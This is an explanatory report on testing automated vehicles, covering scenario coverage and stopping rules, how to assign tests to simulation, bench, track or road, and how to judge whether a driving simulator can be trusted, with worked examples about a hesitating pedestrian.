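The coverage percentage depends on how engineers divide continuous parameters. If they divide a range of pauses from 0 to 3 seconds into three intervals, testing pauses of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 seconds gives 100% coverage. If they divide it into thirty, the same tests cover only 10%. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that safety guidelines require coverage of the operating conditions but leave the boundaries to standards for each field or to expert judgement. Failures can also occur at values between those tested. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites a study in which a regular grid of values missed scenarios more critical than those it included.

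An untested feature does not lower the coverage percentage if nobody has listed it. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) explains that n independent yes-or-no features define 2ⁿ classes of scenario, so ten features define 1,024. Suppose developers have tested all 1,024 and then discover that umbrellas confuse the car's pedestrian detector. Adding umbrellas as an eleventh feature doubles the number of classes. If no test included an umbrella, coverage drops from 100% to 50%, although the car is as safe as before.

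Coverage also doesn't measure how often each class occurs. If a car has passed tests in 99 of 100 classes, the untested one might make up one in a million encounters or one in five, and only the operational profile can show which. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the likelihood of encountering a scenario as a separate measure from coverage. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates part of the operational profile by counting how often each category of scenario occurs per hour in driving data.

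Even with a complete profile, testers need the failure probability in each class. If the car passes all ten randomly chosen tests from a class, they can be 95% confident only that it fails in at most about 26% of such scenarios.

### Choosing scenarios or driving miles

Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to show that neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing is always better at finding faults. In the model, a car has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of the scenarios in actual use. Mileage-based testing draws scenarios at random from actual use, so the chance of missing the fault in t scenarios is (1 − q)ᵗ. If testers instead choose scenarios that each have a chance d of triggering the fault, the chance of missing it is (1 − d)ᵗ. Choosing scenarios is better only if d is larger than q, which depends on how well the testers guess where the car is weak.

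Suppose a fault appears in 5% of encounters with hesitating pedestrians and nowhere else. Testers can either drive until they have met 1,000 scenarios or divide 1,000 tests equally among 100 groups of scenarios, one of which covers encounters with hesitating pedestrians.

| Hesitating pedestrians as a share of actual use | Chance of finding the fault by driving | Chance of finding it with scenario tests |
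|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 99% | 40% |

The scenario tests include ten hesitating pedestrians whether such pedestrians are rare or common in actual use. Driving includes about one if they are rare and about a hundred if they are common. The two methods are about equally good when hesitating pedestrians make up 1% of actual use, the same share as in the scenario tests.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to scenario-based testing, because it is based only on the number of tests, not their cost or danger. Testers can also concentrate their tests on groups where they suspect a weakness, rather than dividing them equally, or use algorithms that search for failures.

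However, Zhao and colleagues point out that scenario tests may remove less risk than driving if the tests find only "5,000-year bugs", like those in the IBM systems, while driving finds a few faults that each cause a failure every five years. Fixing one five-year fault prevents as many failures as fixing a thousand 5,000-year faults.

Rare faults can matter in a large fleet. If the cars together drive for a total of 5,000 years each calendar year, a fault that causes one failure per 5,000 years of driving will cause about one failure a year. If that failure kills someone, fixing the fault may be more urgent than fixing a common one that only dents bumpers.

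Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario tests can also help estimate residual risk, if testers know how often each group of scenarios occurs and how likely each scenario is within its group.

### When to stop

Companies have no agreed rule for when to stop testing. The experts whom Song and colleagues interviewed mentioned coverage, requirements set in advance, mileage targets and engineering experience, and some said time and resources limited the amount of testing. Two mentioned data saturation, which means having enough driving data and seeing the car continue to behave as expected. None reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. The researchers interviewed only nine experts and recruited seven of them through existing contacts.

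A more defensible rule uses the rate at which new kinds of situation still appear in road data. Suppose developers have sorted 20,000 recorded junction encounters into 180 types, 12 of which have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the number of encounters:

12 / 20,000 = 0.06%

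A fleet with five million junction encounters a year would then have about 3,000 that match no type on the list. If that is too many, the developers should keep recording. The estimate can vary widely when the sample is small, as *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns.

Developers can also apply the zero-failure rule to new types of encounter instead of failures. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) does this for software agents that hold conversations. If n encounters in a row include no new type, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3/n of future encounters will be of a new type. To get below one in 10,000, developers need 30,000 encounters without a new type. They should choose this number in advance, because the 95% is only approximate if they check after every encounter and stop as soon as the result looks good enough. The count starts again when the mix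 of situations changes, for example when the cars move to another city.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used the coupon collector's problem (how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set). They sorted motorway scenarios into categories, added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency, and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. If the imaginary category made up one in 10,000 scenarios, they needed about 30,000 to 39,000 draws to be 95% confident of seeing every category.

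When the imaginary category had a probability of one in 1,000, the number of draws needed depended heavily on how finely the real scenarios were divided. It was about 3,900 with 64 categories but 30,000 with 128, because the finer division produced more very rare categories. The training data contained 9,841 scenarios, which would be enough for the coarser division but too few for the finer one.

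All these rules depend on sorting recordings reliably. The neural network that Roßberg and colleagues used assigns every recording to the nearest existing type, so it cannot identify a new one by itself. Developers who count new types need software or people that can recognize when a recording fits no existing type. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) warns that stopping rules can also be fragile when sorting errors create many rare types that do not exist.

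Even a nearly complete list of encounter types is weak evidence that deaths will be rare. After 30,000 encounters with nothing new, types missing from the list could still make up one in 10,000 encounters. At two encounters per mile, the 2013 US death rate corresponds to about one death per 183 million encounters. If every encounter of a missing type were fatal, the car's death rate would be about 18,000 times as high. That assumption is far too pessimistic, but developers need other evidence that the car almost always copes with unfamiliar situations, for example by slowing down and stopping safely.

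It therefore makes sense to combine several stopping conditions and set their thresholds before testing begins. *WM-Cov* (2026), which concerns simulators that use a learned model of the world, proposes stopping when recent runs add little coverage and few new kinds of genuine failure, and when the uncertainty interval around the failure rate is narrow. Simulator errors also have to be rare, and the tests must fully cover the situations that testers have marked as essential. Meeting these conditions shows only that more runs would add little information. If the failure rate is estimated precisely but is too high, the developers have to repair the car and test it again.

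## Deciding which tests to run in simulation, on a bench, on a track or on the road

Simulation is cheap and safe, so it is the natural choice for running a scenario unless the result depends on something the simulator models inaccurately. Song and colleagues found that companies follow no fixed plan for choosing test environments. The experts they interviewed chose according to the function under test, the maturity of the system and what each environment could show. One explained that software simulation may be enough to check how a function behaves but can't expose hardware failures or delays.

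### A procedure for assigning tests

Testers can assign each test in five steps:

1. State the question, such as "Does the car stop in time if the pedestrian pauses and then steps out?"
2. List the parts of reality that could change the answer, and the range of conditions that each has to cover. Here they include the pedestrian's timing, the delay before the car brakes and the grip of the road.
3. Rule out every environment in which one of these parts is neither real nor modelled accurately enough over that range.
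4. Choose the least hazardous of the remaining environments, and the cheapest if several are equally safe.
5. After the run, check that every model stayed within the range where it is accurate. If one did not, discard the result and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is hardest for camera-based networks, because nobody can list all the image features that affect them. This is a good reason to include real sensors in some tests.

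Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, describe a more detailed version with eight steps. Schuldt's earlier method counted the quality of the simulation models as one item in a weighted score, alongside time and operating costs. Steimle and colleagues argue that accuracy has to be a precondition, because otherwise a fast and cheap set-up could score highest even if it is too inaccurate to answer the question. Among the set-ups that are accurate enough, their method picks the one with the lowest cost. For tests that could injure someone, it makes sense to consider danger before cost.

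They illustrate the method with invented numbers. A car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h when another car overtakes and cuts in 20 metres ahead. A laboratory bench has the car's real control computer and two models of how the car moves. The simple model is accurate up to a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², and the detailed one up to 8 m/s². The testers expect the car to brake gently in its lane, so they choose the simple model, which has a cost score of 3, compared with 4 for the detailed model and 8 for a real test vehicle. But the car swerves into the next lane, with a sideways acceleration of 3.5 m/s². The testers have to discard the result, even if the car avoided a collision, and repeat the run with the detailed model. Always using the most detailed model would prevent such repeats but slow down the runs that don't need it.

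Step 3 is the weak point because, as Steimle and colleagues note, engineers have no accepted way to measure the range in which a model is accurate for most kinds of sensor model. A strict tester would have to rule these models out, so in practice experts use their judgement. Connecting two accurate models can also introduce delays or numerical errors, so testers need to check the combination as well as each model.

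A simulator may be suitable for some values of a parameter but not for others. In *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) give the example of a truck reversing to a loading dock while a fixed camera checks for people behind it. They rate each test environment from 1 to 3 on how well it limits hazards, how complex a test it can handle, how accurately it reproduces the surroundings and how closely the tested system matches the production version. An environment qualifies only if it covers the required conditions and reaches the required level on all four ratings.

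The CARLA simulator lets testers set the position of the sun, but Skoglund and colleagues consider its simulated glare unreliable. When the sun is no more than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 10 degrees of a particular direction, their program lowers CARLA's rating and assigns the test to a bench with a scale-model truck. The program is a prototype and can't yet handle conditions with both a lower and an upper limit, such as temperature.

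### Describing a set-up by its parts

To apply step 3, testers need to know which parts of each set-up are real. Labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" do not tell them, because this one covers both the golf cart that Ryan and colleagues tested on rollers and a bench, described by Steimle and colleagues, on which only the control computer and its software are real. The six components that Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish in their 2026 survey make the difference clear:

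| Component | What it includes | Bench with a control computer | Golf cart on rollers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road, weather and light | Simulated | A laboratory room in place of a road |
| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | Simulated | Panels in place of people and cars |
| Perception | Sensors and the data they produce | Simulated | Real |
| Localization | The system's estimate of its own position and motion | Simulated | Not reported |
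| Actuation | Steering, braking, acceleration and the resulting motion | Simulated | Real wheels, but the cart stays in place |
| Control hardware | On-board computer and driving software | Real | Real |

"Scenario" has a narrower meaning in this list than elsewhere because it excludes other road users. The table shows that a faulty camera could affect the result with the golf cart but not on the bench. Neither set-up would show how far the vehicle slides when it brakes on a wet road.

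A component can also be partly real. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it mixed if a run combines real and simulated elements, as when a real car reacts to virtual traffic, and pseudo-real if it is a model built from real measurements, such as a pedestrian's movements reconstructed from a recording. Steimle and colleagues use the term emulated for physical stand-ins such as crash-test dummies, which fit neither description. They point out that a balloon car may produce different sensor data from a real one.

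The survey shows that a few labels can convey little about a test. When Lambertenghi and colleagues grouped the six components into scene, sensing and control, 37 combinations of real and simulated parts appeared in only one study each. Even a description of all six components can omit important details. For example, "simulated actuation" could refer to either of the two motion models in the motorway example, so testers should also record which model they used and under what conditions it is accurate.

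### What each environment can support

*Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing* (Antkiewicz, Kahn and colleagues, 2020) compares simulation with three kinds of track test, using real road users, dummies or mixed reality. According to Steimle and colleagues, Antkiewicz and colleagues based the comparison on their experience with six scenarios and concluded that effective testing uses a mix of these methods. The table below also covers recordings, benches and public roads. Its numbers of runs are rough estimates for one round of testing.

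| Environment | Cost per run | Repeatability | Number of runs | Danger | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Very low | Same input every time | Thousands or more | None | What the software detects in real sensor data | Whether the car would have avoided a collision |
| Simulation with the real software | Low | High if the simulator's timing is stable | Thousands to millions | None | How the car decides across many variations, including deadly ones | Effects of real hardware, or of anything modelled badly |
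| Hardware bench | Medium | High | Hundreds to thousands | Slight, to laboratory staff | Timing and faults of the real electronics | Anything that depends on a badly modelled part |
| Mixed reality on a track | High | Medium | Dozens to hundreds | Staff nearby | Real braking and steering in response to virtual people | Detection of real people |
| Track with dummies | High | Medium, since weather and road surface change | Dozens to hundreds | Staff on the track | Sensing and braking together, for movements set in advance | How people react to the car |
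| Supervised public driving | High | None | However many traffic provides | Passengers and the public | How people behave and which situations occur | What would have happened if the supervisor had not intervened |

An expert at a testing company told Song and colleagues that before a track test, engineers may have to fit the vehicle with cameras, positioning equipment and devices that read its internal signals. Skoglund and colleagues say that practical difficulties limit how complex a track test can be, and that some tests are too dangerous to run on a track.

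### Why a recording cannot show how an encounter would have ended

Replay uses real sensor data and puts nobody at risk, but it is an open-loop test, meaning that the software's decisions don't affect the data it receives next. Suppose a test car was recorded approaching a crossing at a steady 20 km/h, and developers replay the data to new software that decides to brake at 3 m/s². After one second, a real car would be 1.5 metres further back than the recorded one and travelling at about 9 km/h, but the next image still shows the view from the faster car. A pedestrian in the recording also keeps waiting, even though they might have started to cross if they had noticed the car slowing.

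If the software brakes when the recorded vehicle did not, it spends the rest of a replay-style test responding to a situation that its braking would have changed. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which replay-style and closed-loop tests differed in which inputs caused failures.

Recordings are better suited to narrower questions, such as how far away the pedestrian was when the software first detected them. Developers can also turn a recording into a simulated scene in which the car moves freely, but then the images again come from a model. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that such a simulator may reproduce the recording accurately but be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path.

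### An allocation for the hesitating pedestrian

Suppose developers want evidence that their car can safely turn right past a hesitating pedestrian. They have to answer several questions, each of which depends on different parts of the real world. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Question | Environment | What has to be real or accurately modelled | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
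| Does the software detect the pedestrian, and how quickly? | Replay | Sensor data | 3,000 recorded encounters |
| Does the car respond safely to different people and timings? | Simulation | Driving software, pedestrian behaviour, detection errors | 24,000 runs |
| Does the on-board computer send the brake command in time? | Hardware bench | Computer, software, amount of incoming data | 300 runs |
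| Does the whole car stop where the simulator predicted? | Track with a dummy | Sensors, computer, brakes, road surface | 36 runs |
| Do real pedestrians behave like the simulated ones? | Supervised driving | Pedestrians and their view of the car | 300 encounters |

If the software detects the pedestrian in all 3,000 recordings, the developers can be 95% confident, by the zero-failure rule, that its miss rate is at most about 0.1%. The recordings also show how late the detections come, so the developers can include realistic delays in the simulation.

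For the simulation, the developers divide the car's speed into ten intervals, the pedestrian's first pause into twelve and walking speed into five, which gives 600 combinations. They run each combination with ten simulated individuals and four detection delays, for a total of 24,000 runs. Each pause interval lasts a quarter of a second because a car at 20 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time, enough to turn a safe stop into a collision. The developers need several individuals because Wang and colleagues found that some unsafe encounters occur only with certain people. At one minute per run, twenty simulators would finish in 20 hours. The share of runs that fail would not be the failure rate in traffic, because the developers chose the combinations without regard to how often each occurs.

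The bench runs in real time. At three minutes per run, including the reset, repeating all 24,000 simulated runs would take 50 days without a break. The developers instead run the 30 simulated cases with the least time to spare ten times each, which takes 15 hours. If no brake command is late and the delays vary independently, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of commands in such cases would be late. They then put the measured delays into the simulator and repeat the close cases.

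On the track, the developers run twelve cases three times each to see how much the result varies between identical attempts. At 20 minutes per run, this takes 12 hours. The developers use these runs to check the simulator's predictions. The runs cannot show that failures are rare, because even 36 passes would put the upper bound on the failure rate at only about 8%. Steimle and colleagues describe work by Böde and colleagues that divides the testing in the same way, using simulation to test the car and driving tests to check the simulator. Böde and colleagues calculated the cheapest split from the cost of each kind of run.

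In supervised driving, the developers watch for behaviour that the simulated pedestrians never show. If 300 encounters reveal none, such behaviour probably accounts for less than 1% of hesitations. Collecting 300 encounters takes about 15,000 miles, assuming two scenarios per mile, 1% of which involve a hesitating pedestrian. Ten cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would drive that distance in 11 days. The encounters arise in normal driving, and the supervisor brakes whenever in doubt. Even 300 encounters without a collision would be weak evidence of safety, because the upper bound on the collision rate would still be about 1% per encounter.

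It makes sense to start with the safest environments, but Song and colleagues found that testers return to earlier environments as the software and scenarios change. In this example, a new kind of hesitation on the road would lead to more simulated runs.

None of these tests deliberately puts a real person in front of a moving car. Mixed reality may partly substitute for doing so. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a test bed in which Zofka and colleagues placed a real pedestrian in a mixed-reality environment. This set-up could let a person hesitate in front of a car without standing in its path.

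### Common misallocations

Some developers test a car's driving decisions by giving the software a perfect list of nearby objects and their positions. This is a reasonable way to test planning, but it doesn't test whether the car would have detected those objects. For example, supplying the true positions to the small indoor car hid the lidar errors. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual testing permits idealised perception within a set procedure. They point out that passing it does not show that a car's perception is robust.

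Another mistake is to spend track time on cases that simulation has already settled. At 20 km/h, a car that brakes a tenth of a second later than simulated travels about 56 centimetres further. If the simulated car stopped 40 centimetres from the pedestrian, that delay would cause a collision, so a track test is worthwhile. If it stopped 5 metres away, the real car would have to brake nearly a second late to hit the pedestrian.

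Zhang's *Simulation Verification & Validation* describes using simulation to narrow many scenarios to a few interesting ones for physical testing. This saves time, but it works only if the simulator resembles reality. If the car easily passes a scenario in simulation that it would fail in reality, that scenario will never be tested on the track. The developers in the example could guard against this by choosing eight of their twelve track cases from the close results and the other four at random from the easy passes.

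Developers can also overrate a test because it includes more hardware. For example, a bench test of how well a car predicts what a pedestrian will do uses a real computer, but the pedestrian is still simulated. Unless the computer's timing affects the prediction, 300 bench runs give no better evidence of its accuracy than 300 simulator runs, and they take much longer.

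## Checking that the simulator can be trusted for the claim

Before developers rely on a simulated test, they need evidence that the simulator is accurate enough for the question they are asking. Simulator credibility is justified trust in a simulator for one stated use. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, define it similarly and consider its assessment subjective because no precise metric exists for it. Engineers can still assess it systematically by following a fixed series of steps. The table uses invented figures to apply these steps to the car that turns right past a hesitating pedestrian.

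| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| State the intended use and the cost of a wrong answer | Decide whether the car stops in time. A false pass could kill someone. |
| Verify the code | Check that the simulator solves its equations correctly and delivers each image on time. |
| Validate each model | Compare the simulated camera, brakes and pedestrians with real measurements. |
| Validate the whole | Compare complete simulated stops with real ones. |
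| Quantify the uncertainty | Establish that simulated stopping points are accurate to within 60 centimetres. |
| Fix the limits of valid use | Dry roads, daylight, speeds up to 40 km/h |
| Control versions | Record which simulator, models and driving software the comparisons used. |

The simulator's intended use determines how strict the other checks have to be. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that finding failures, comparing software versions, deciding whether a system passes or fails, and estimating risk in operation each need different evidence. A rough simulator may be good enough to find failures that engineers then try to reproduce on a track. The simulator has to be much more accurate if a simulated pass is the only evidence that a car brakes for a child.

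### Checking the code and the models

Verifying the code means checking that the simulator does what its programmers intended, whether or not their design matches reality. For example, the simulator's braking equation may be right while a programming error delivers every camera image late. ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers the tools that developers use to test safety-critical decisions. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, developers have to specify how they will use each tool and show that it meets the specification. Established products need this check too. Ryan and colleagues found that off-the-shelf simulation tools did not perform as they had expected, and warn that such tools may fall short of the quality usual in safety-critical testing.

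Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with reality, and each kind of model needs its own comparison. For a brake model, they can compare simulated and measured deceleration. For a lidar model, they can check whether the same object detector performs equally well on simulated and real data. For simulated traffic, they can compare speeds and gaps between vehicles with those on real roads.

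Two rain models set to the same number of millimetres per hour can affect a camera differently, so matching the setting is not enough. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends checking both whether the simulated rain resembles real rain and whether it affects the car's perception in the same way.

### Why accurate parts can make an inaccurate whole

Barbedienne and colleagues point out that acceptable errors in individual models can add up to an unacceptable error in the complete simulator. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h, and three of the simulator's models are slightly too favourable:

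| Model | Error | Effect on the stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Detects the pedestrian 0.1 seconds too early | 83 cm |
| On-board computer | Sends the brake command 0.05 seconds too early | 42 cm |
| Brakes | Slow the car at 8 m/s² instead of 7.5 | 29 cm |

Together, these errors make the simulated car stop about 1.5 metres too soon. If the simulated car stops 1 metre short of the pedestrian, the real car would hit the person at about 10 km/h. Errors can also cancel out. A camera model that is too fast and a brake model that is too weak might produce the right stopping point at 30 km/h but the wrong one at 50 km/h, so engineers need to check each model separately as well as the whole simulator.

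Engineers can use sensitivity analysis to find which parts of the simulator need the most careful checking. In the Morris method, which Barbedienne and colleagues describe, they start from a random combination of parameter values, change one parameter at a time by a fixed step, and record how much the result changes. They repeat this from other starting points. A parameter with a large average effect has a strong influence, and one whose effect varies widely probably interacts with others or has a non-linear effect. With 20 parameters and 10 starting points, this takes 210 runs. The method also works when a supplier delivers a model as a sealed program, because engineers need only its inputs and outputs.

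An analysis around a single typical case would take only 21 runs, but it could be misleading, because a delay that is harmless in that case can cause a collision in one with a smaller safety margin. Both analyses rank individual parameters, so they do not directly measure how much a whole model, such as the camera model, contributes to the result.

### Adequate for braking, useless for camera perception

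A simulator can predict a car's braking well and still be no use for testing its camera perception. Once the car has detected a pedestrian, stopping in time depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure, such as speed, mass, brake delay and road grip, but whether the camera network detects the pedestrian at all depends on image features that nobody can list.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) relies on this difference. The protocol took effect in January 2026 and lets car manufacturers use simulation to predict how their cars will perform in crash-avoidance tests. A manufacturer first compares its simulator with its own physical tests and submits predictions for a grid of speeds and positions. Euro NCAP then tests a random selection of these cases with a real car.

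For pedestrian crossings, the provisional limits allow the simulation and the physical test to differ by up to 0.25 seconds in the time left before a collision when emergency braking starts. At 30 km/h, the car travels about 2 metres in that time. The impact speed may differ by up to 1 metre per second, or 3.6 km/h, and the deceleration curves also have to be similar enough. Euro NCAP rejects the simulation results for a group of scenarios if fewer than 75% of the physical checks in that group meet the criteria.

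The protocol allows manufacturers to assume perfect perception, meaning that the simulated car recognises every object in its sensors' idealised field of view with complete certainty. A simulator could therefore meet all the limits without producing any camera images. The physical checks use the car's real sensors, so they could reveal a perception failure, but only under the conditions of those track tests.

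### A simulator that could not repeat its tests

The golf-cart tests that Ryan and colleagues describe were part of TIGARS, a project that examined gaps in the safety assurance of autonomous vehicles. The team narrowed the simulated lidar's field of view to 15 degrees either side of straight ahead, arguing that this made no difference to the test cases it was running.

This justification does not extend to other tests. At a distance of 10 metres, such a narrow view covers only 2.7 metres to each side, so the lidar would miss a pedestrian standing 4 metres to the side. The simulator would therefore be unsuitable for testing a right turn past a pedestrian on the side street.

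Because the simulator processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, after 20 seconds the cart's software could be reacting to a scene that was a second old. A vehicle at 20 km/h travels 5.6 metres in one second. The team tried to synchronise the lidar and the object detector by making the faster one wait for the slower, but this did not remove the overall lag. Only a simulator with strict real-time control would have solved the problem, which the team considered impractical with off-the-shelf software.

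The delays also varied from run to run. This undermined regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after changing the software to check that they have not broken anything. A new failure could come from a different delay instead of the software change, so Ryan and colleagues conclude that testers would have to examine every result closely.

Developers with such a simulator can run the old and new versions many times each and compare how often they fail. But this takes far more runs, and small differences remain uncertain. For example, the old version might fail 3 of 20 runs and the new one 6 of 20. Even if the update had made no difference, at least six of the nine failures would fall in the new version's runs by chance about 23% of the time.

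Ryan and colleagues still found simulation worthwhile, because a physical test environment that closely resembles real use is complex and expensive to prepare.

### Uncertainty, limits and versions

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish variation between simulated runs from uncertainty about how well the simulator matches reality. Repeating a simulation reduces only the uncertainty caused by variation between runs. In the braking example, thousands of runs might establish the average simulated stopping point to within a centimetre, but that point would still be 1.5 metres short of the real one. Developers can correct an average result for such a bias if they have enough matched runs, in which the same concrete scenario is run in simulation and in reality.

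Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving the verdict unresolved when a realistic simulator error could change a pass into a fail. For example, if simulated stopping points are accurate to within 60 centimetres, a simulated car that stops 3 metres from a pedestrian passes, but one that stops 40 centimetres away needs a physical test.

Testers also have to say what a confidence figure refers to. "90% confidence" could describe an estimate of the car's real failure rate, the chance that simulation and reality give the same verdict, or how thorough the assessment was. If failures are rare, a simulator could agree with reality in 90% of cases and still miss most real failures.

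Where a simulator can be trusted depends on the conditions in which engineers have compared it with physical tests. United Nations guidelines, as Lambertenghi and colleagues describe them, recommend such comparisons and call for developers to justify any use of the simulator outside those conditions. For example, engineers who have compared braking at 20 and 40 km/h on dry roads have good reason to trust the simulator at 30 km/h, because nothing about braking changes abruptly between those speeds, but much less reason to trust it on ice.

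Engineers need to track versions of the simulator and driving software because each comparison with physical tests applies only to the versions used in it. An update can make a simulator more accurate in some conditions and less accurate in others. A new rain model changes the simulated camera images but not braking on a dry road, so engineers can keep their dry braking comparisons and repeat only the camera comparisons in rain. If they retrain the neural network that processes camera images, they may have to repeat all the camera comparisons.

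Developers cannot be sure which checks to repeat. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose experiments comparing selective rechecking with a full recheck after a known change, to measure how much physical testing the selective approach saves and how many wrong verdicts it misses.

### The first international standard

On 7 October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which sets out how to qualify virtual test environments for automated driving. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that no internationally agreed method for judging them previously existed. Manufacturers can use the specification to support the simulation evidence they submit under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

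The standard assesses a simulator at three levels: its performance, the process by which its developers built it, and the way testers use it. A car manufacturer might address them with evidence like this:

| Level | Possible evidence | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Simulated and real stops end at nearly the same point | The simulated brakes are too strong |
| Development process | Records of the code checks and the data behind each model | Developers adjusted the simulator until it matched the very tests they used to check it |
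| Usage | Proof that each test stayed within the simulator's limits | Testers used a simulator checked in daylight for a test at night |

Good results at one level cannot make up for problems at another. An accurate and carefully built simulator still gives misleading results if testers use it outside its limits.

According to ISO (2026), the standard covers both open-loop and closed-loop tests. It covers neither the validation of individual models, such as sensor or vehicle-motion models, nor the performance of the driving system itself. According to ISO's description of an earlier draft, the scheme may extend to tests with real electronics or a real vehicle.

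The standard's two project leaders, Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada and Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, had earlier developed a qualification procedure with colleagues, with the help of physical tests at Transport Canada's track (*Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*).

Barbedienne and colleagues describe the requirements in NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B, which cover traceable data, verification, validation, technical review and management. Engineers have to meet these requirements throughout a model's life and review them after every change. This takes so much work that the standard mainly suits highly critical simulations. Another framework, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, rates a model's maturity in several areas, including its physics, its code and its treatment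 of uncertainty. The ratings quickly show where a model is weak, but the method mainly suits three-dimensional models.

Barbedienne and colleagues criticise these older frameworks for being designed for standalone models. None offers a systematic way to judge how errors spread when engineers connect several models. ISO/PAS 34506 covers the complete simulator but leaves out the individual models. Engineers could therefore use both approaches, assessing the brake model with a framework like NASA's and the complete simulator with ISO's.

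Another weakness of the older frameworks is that they rely largely on what developers report about their own models. This is especially a problem when a supplier delivers a model without the data behind it. Euro NCAP's random physical checks reduce the problem, because a manufacturer cannot know in advance which of its predictions Euro NCAP will test.

### Why similar images do not mean similar verdicts

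A difference between simulation and reality matters to a test only if it changes what the car does and that change affects the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that researchers need evidence for each of these effects. Sharper simulated images may not change how the car drives, but a timing error invisible in the images may turn a pass into a fail when the car has barely enough room to brake.

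Image comparisons usually measure how similar two pictures are overall. Suppose a simulated street matches a photograph almost perfectly but lacks the faint reflection that makes the network miss a pedestrian. The reflection is tiny, so the similarity score is high, yet the simulated car brakes and the real one does not. Conversely, a simulated street with crude buildings would get a low score, but the simulated and real tests would still give the same verdict if buildings didn't affect the network's output.

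The 2026 survey shows how seldom researchers measure several links in the chain. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the metrics in 235 studies into four main families:

| What researchers compared | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed and path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

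Only 61 studies reported metrics from more than one family, and only three used all four. Even these studies may not show that a difference in the images caused a difference in the verdict, since researchers can measure both without connecting them.

The survey found that 179 studies, or 76%, tried to reduce the reality gap, while 56 only measured it. Of the 103 that tried to reduce the gap without also measuring it, 15 did not substantively evaluate whether their method worked. Even when a method works, the remaining gap may be too large. For example, a better lidar model could halve the difference between simulated and real lidar data, but the simulated data could still be too clean to cause the errors that made the small indoor car crash.

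Some researchers run the same test in several simulators, which can reveal errors specific to one of them. But simulators can share an error, for example if they all use the same simplified model of pedestrians. Their agreement then doesn't show that a real car would behave the same way.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

In a conventional simulator, people design the streets and program the rules. A learned simulator gets much of its content from recordings, either by reconstructing one real drive or by generating new scenes with a model trained on many videos.

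In neural reconstruction, software turns recordings from one drive into a three-dimensional scene. A common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a huge number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. The software adjusts the blobs until the images it computes match the recorded ones. It can then compute what a camera would have seen from a slightly different position, which lets developers test a car that brakes earlier or steers a little further left than the recorded one.

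However, the reconstruction has no data about the pavement behind a parked van if the car's sensors never recorded it. Waymo notes that purely reconstructed scenes therefore break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original drive.

A generative world model can fill in the missing pavement. In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, built on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and other road users, or describe the weather they want in words. They can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road.

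The model generates plausible scenes, but they may not match what was really there. Behind the van, it could show an empty pavement or a child about to run out. Either could occur, so both scenes are useful to developers looking for failures, but they cannot be used to establish what would have happened if the recorded car had taken a different route.

Simulations of rare events are also the hardest to check. If a fleet has never encountered an elephant, its developers have no recordings of how their lidar responds to one. They can see that the generated elephant looks right, but they can't tell whether the simulated lidar data is accurate.

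Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend testing learned simulators for accuracy from new viewpoints, realistic reactions by other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. They also advise keeping the test data separate from the data used to train the simulator or the driving software. Otherwise, the same gaps in the data could affect both. For example, if the recordings contain few wheelchair users, the simulator may rarely generate them and the driving software may be bad at detecting them, so simulated tests could miss the problem.

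### Koopman's objection and Waabi's realism score

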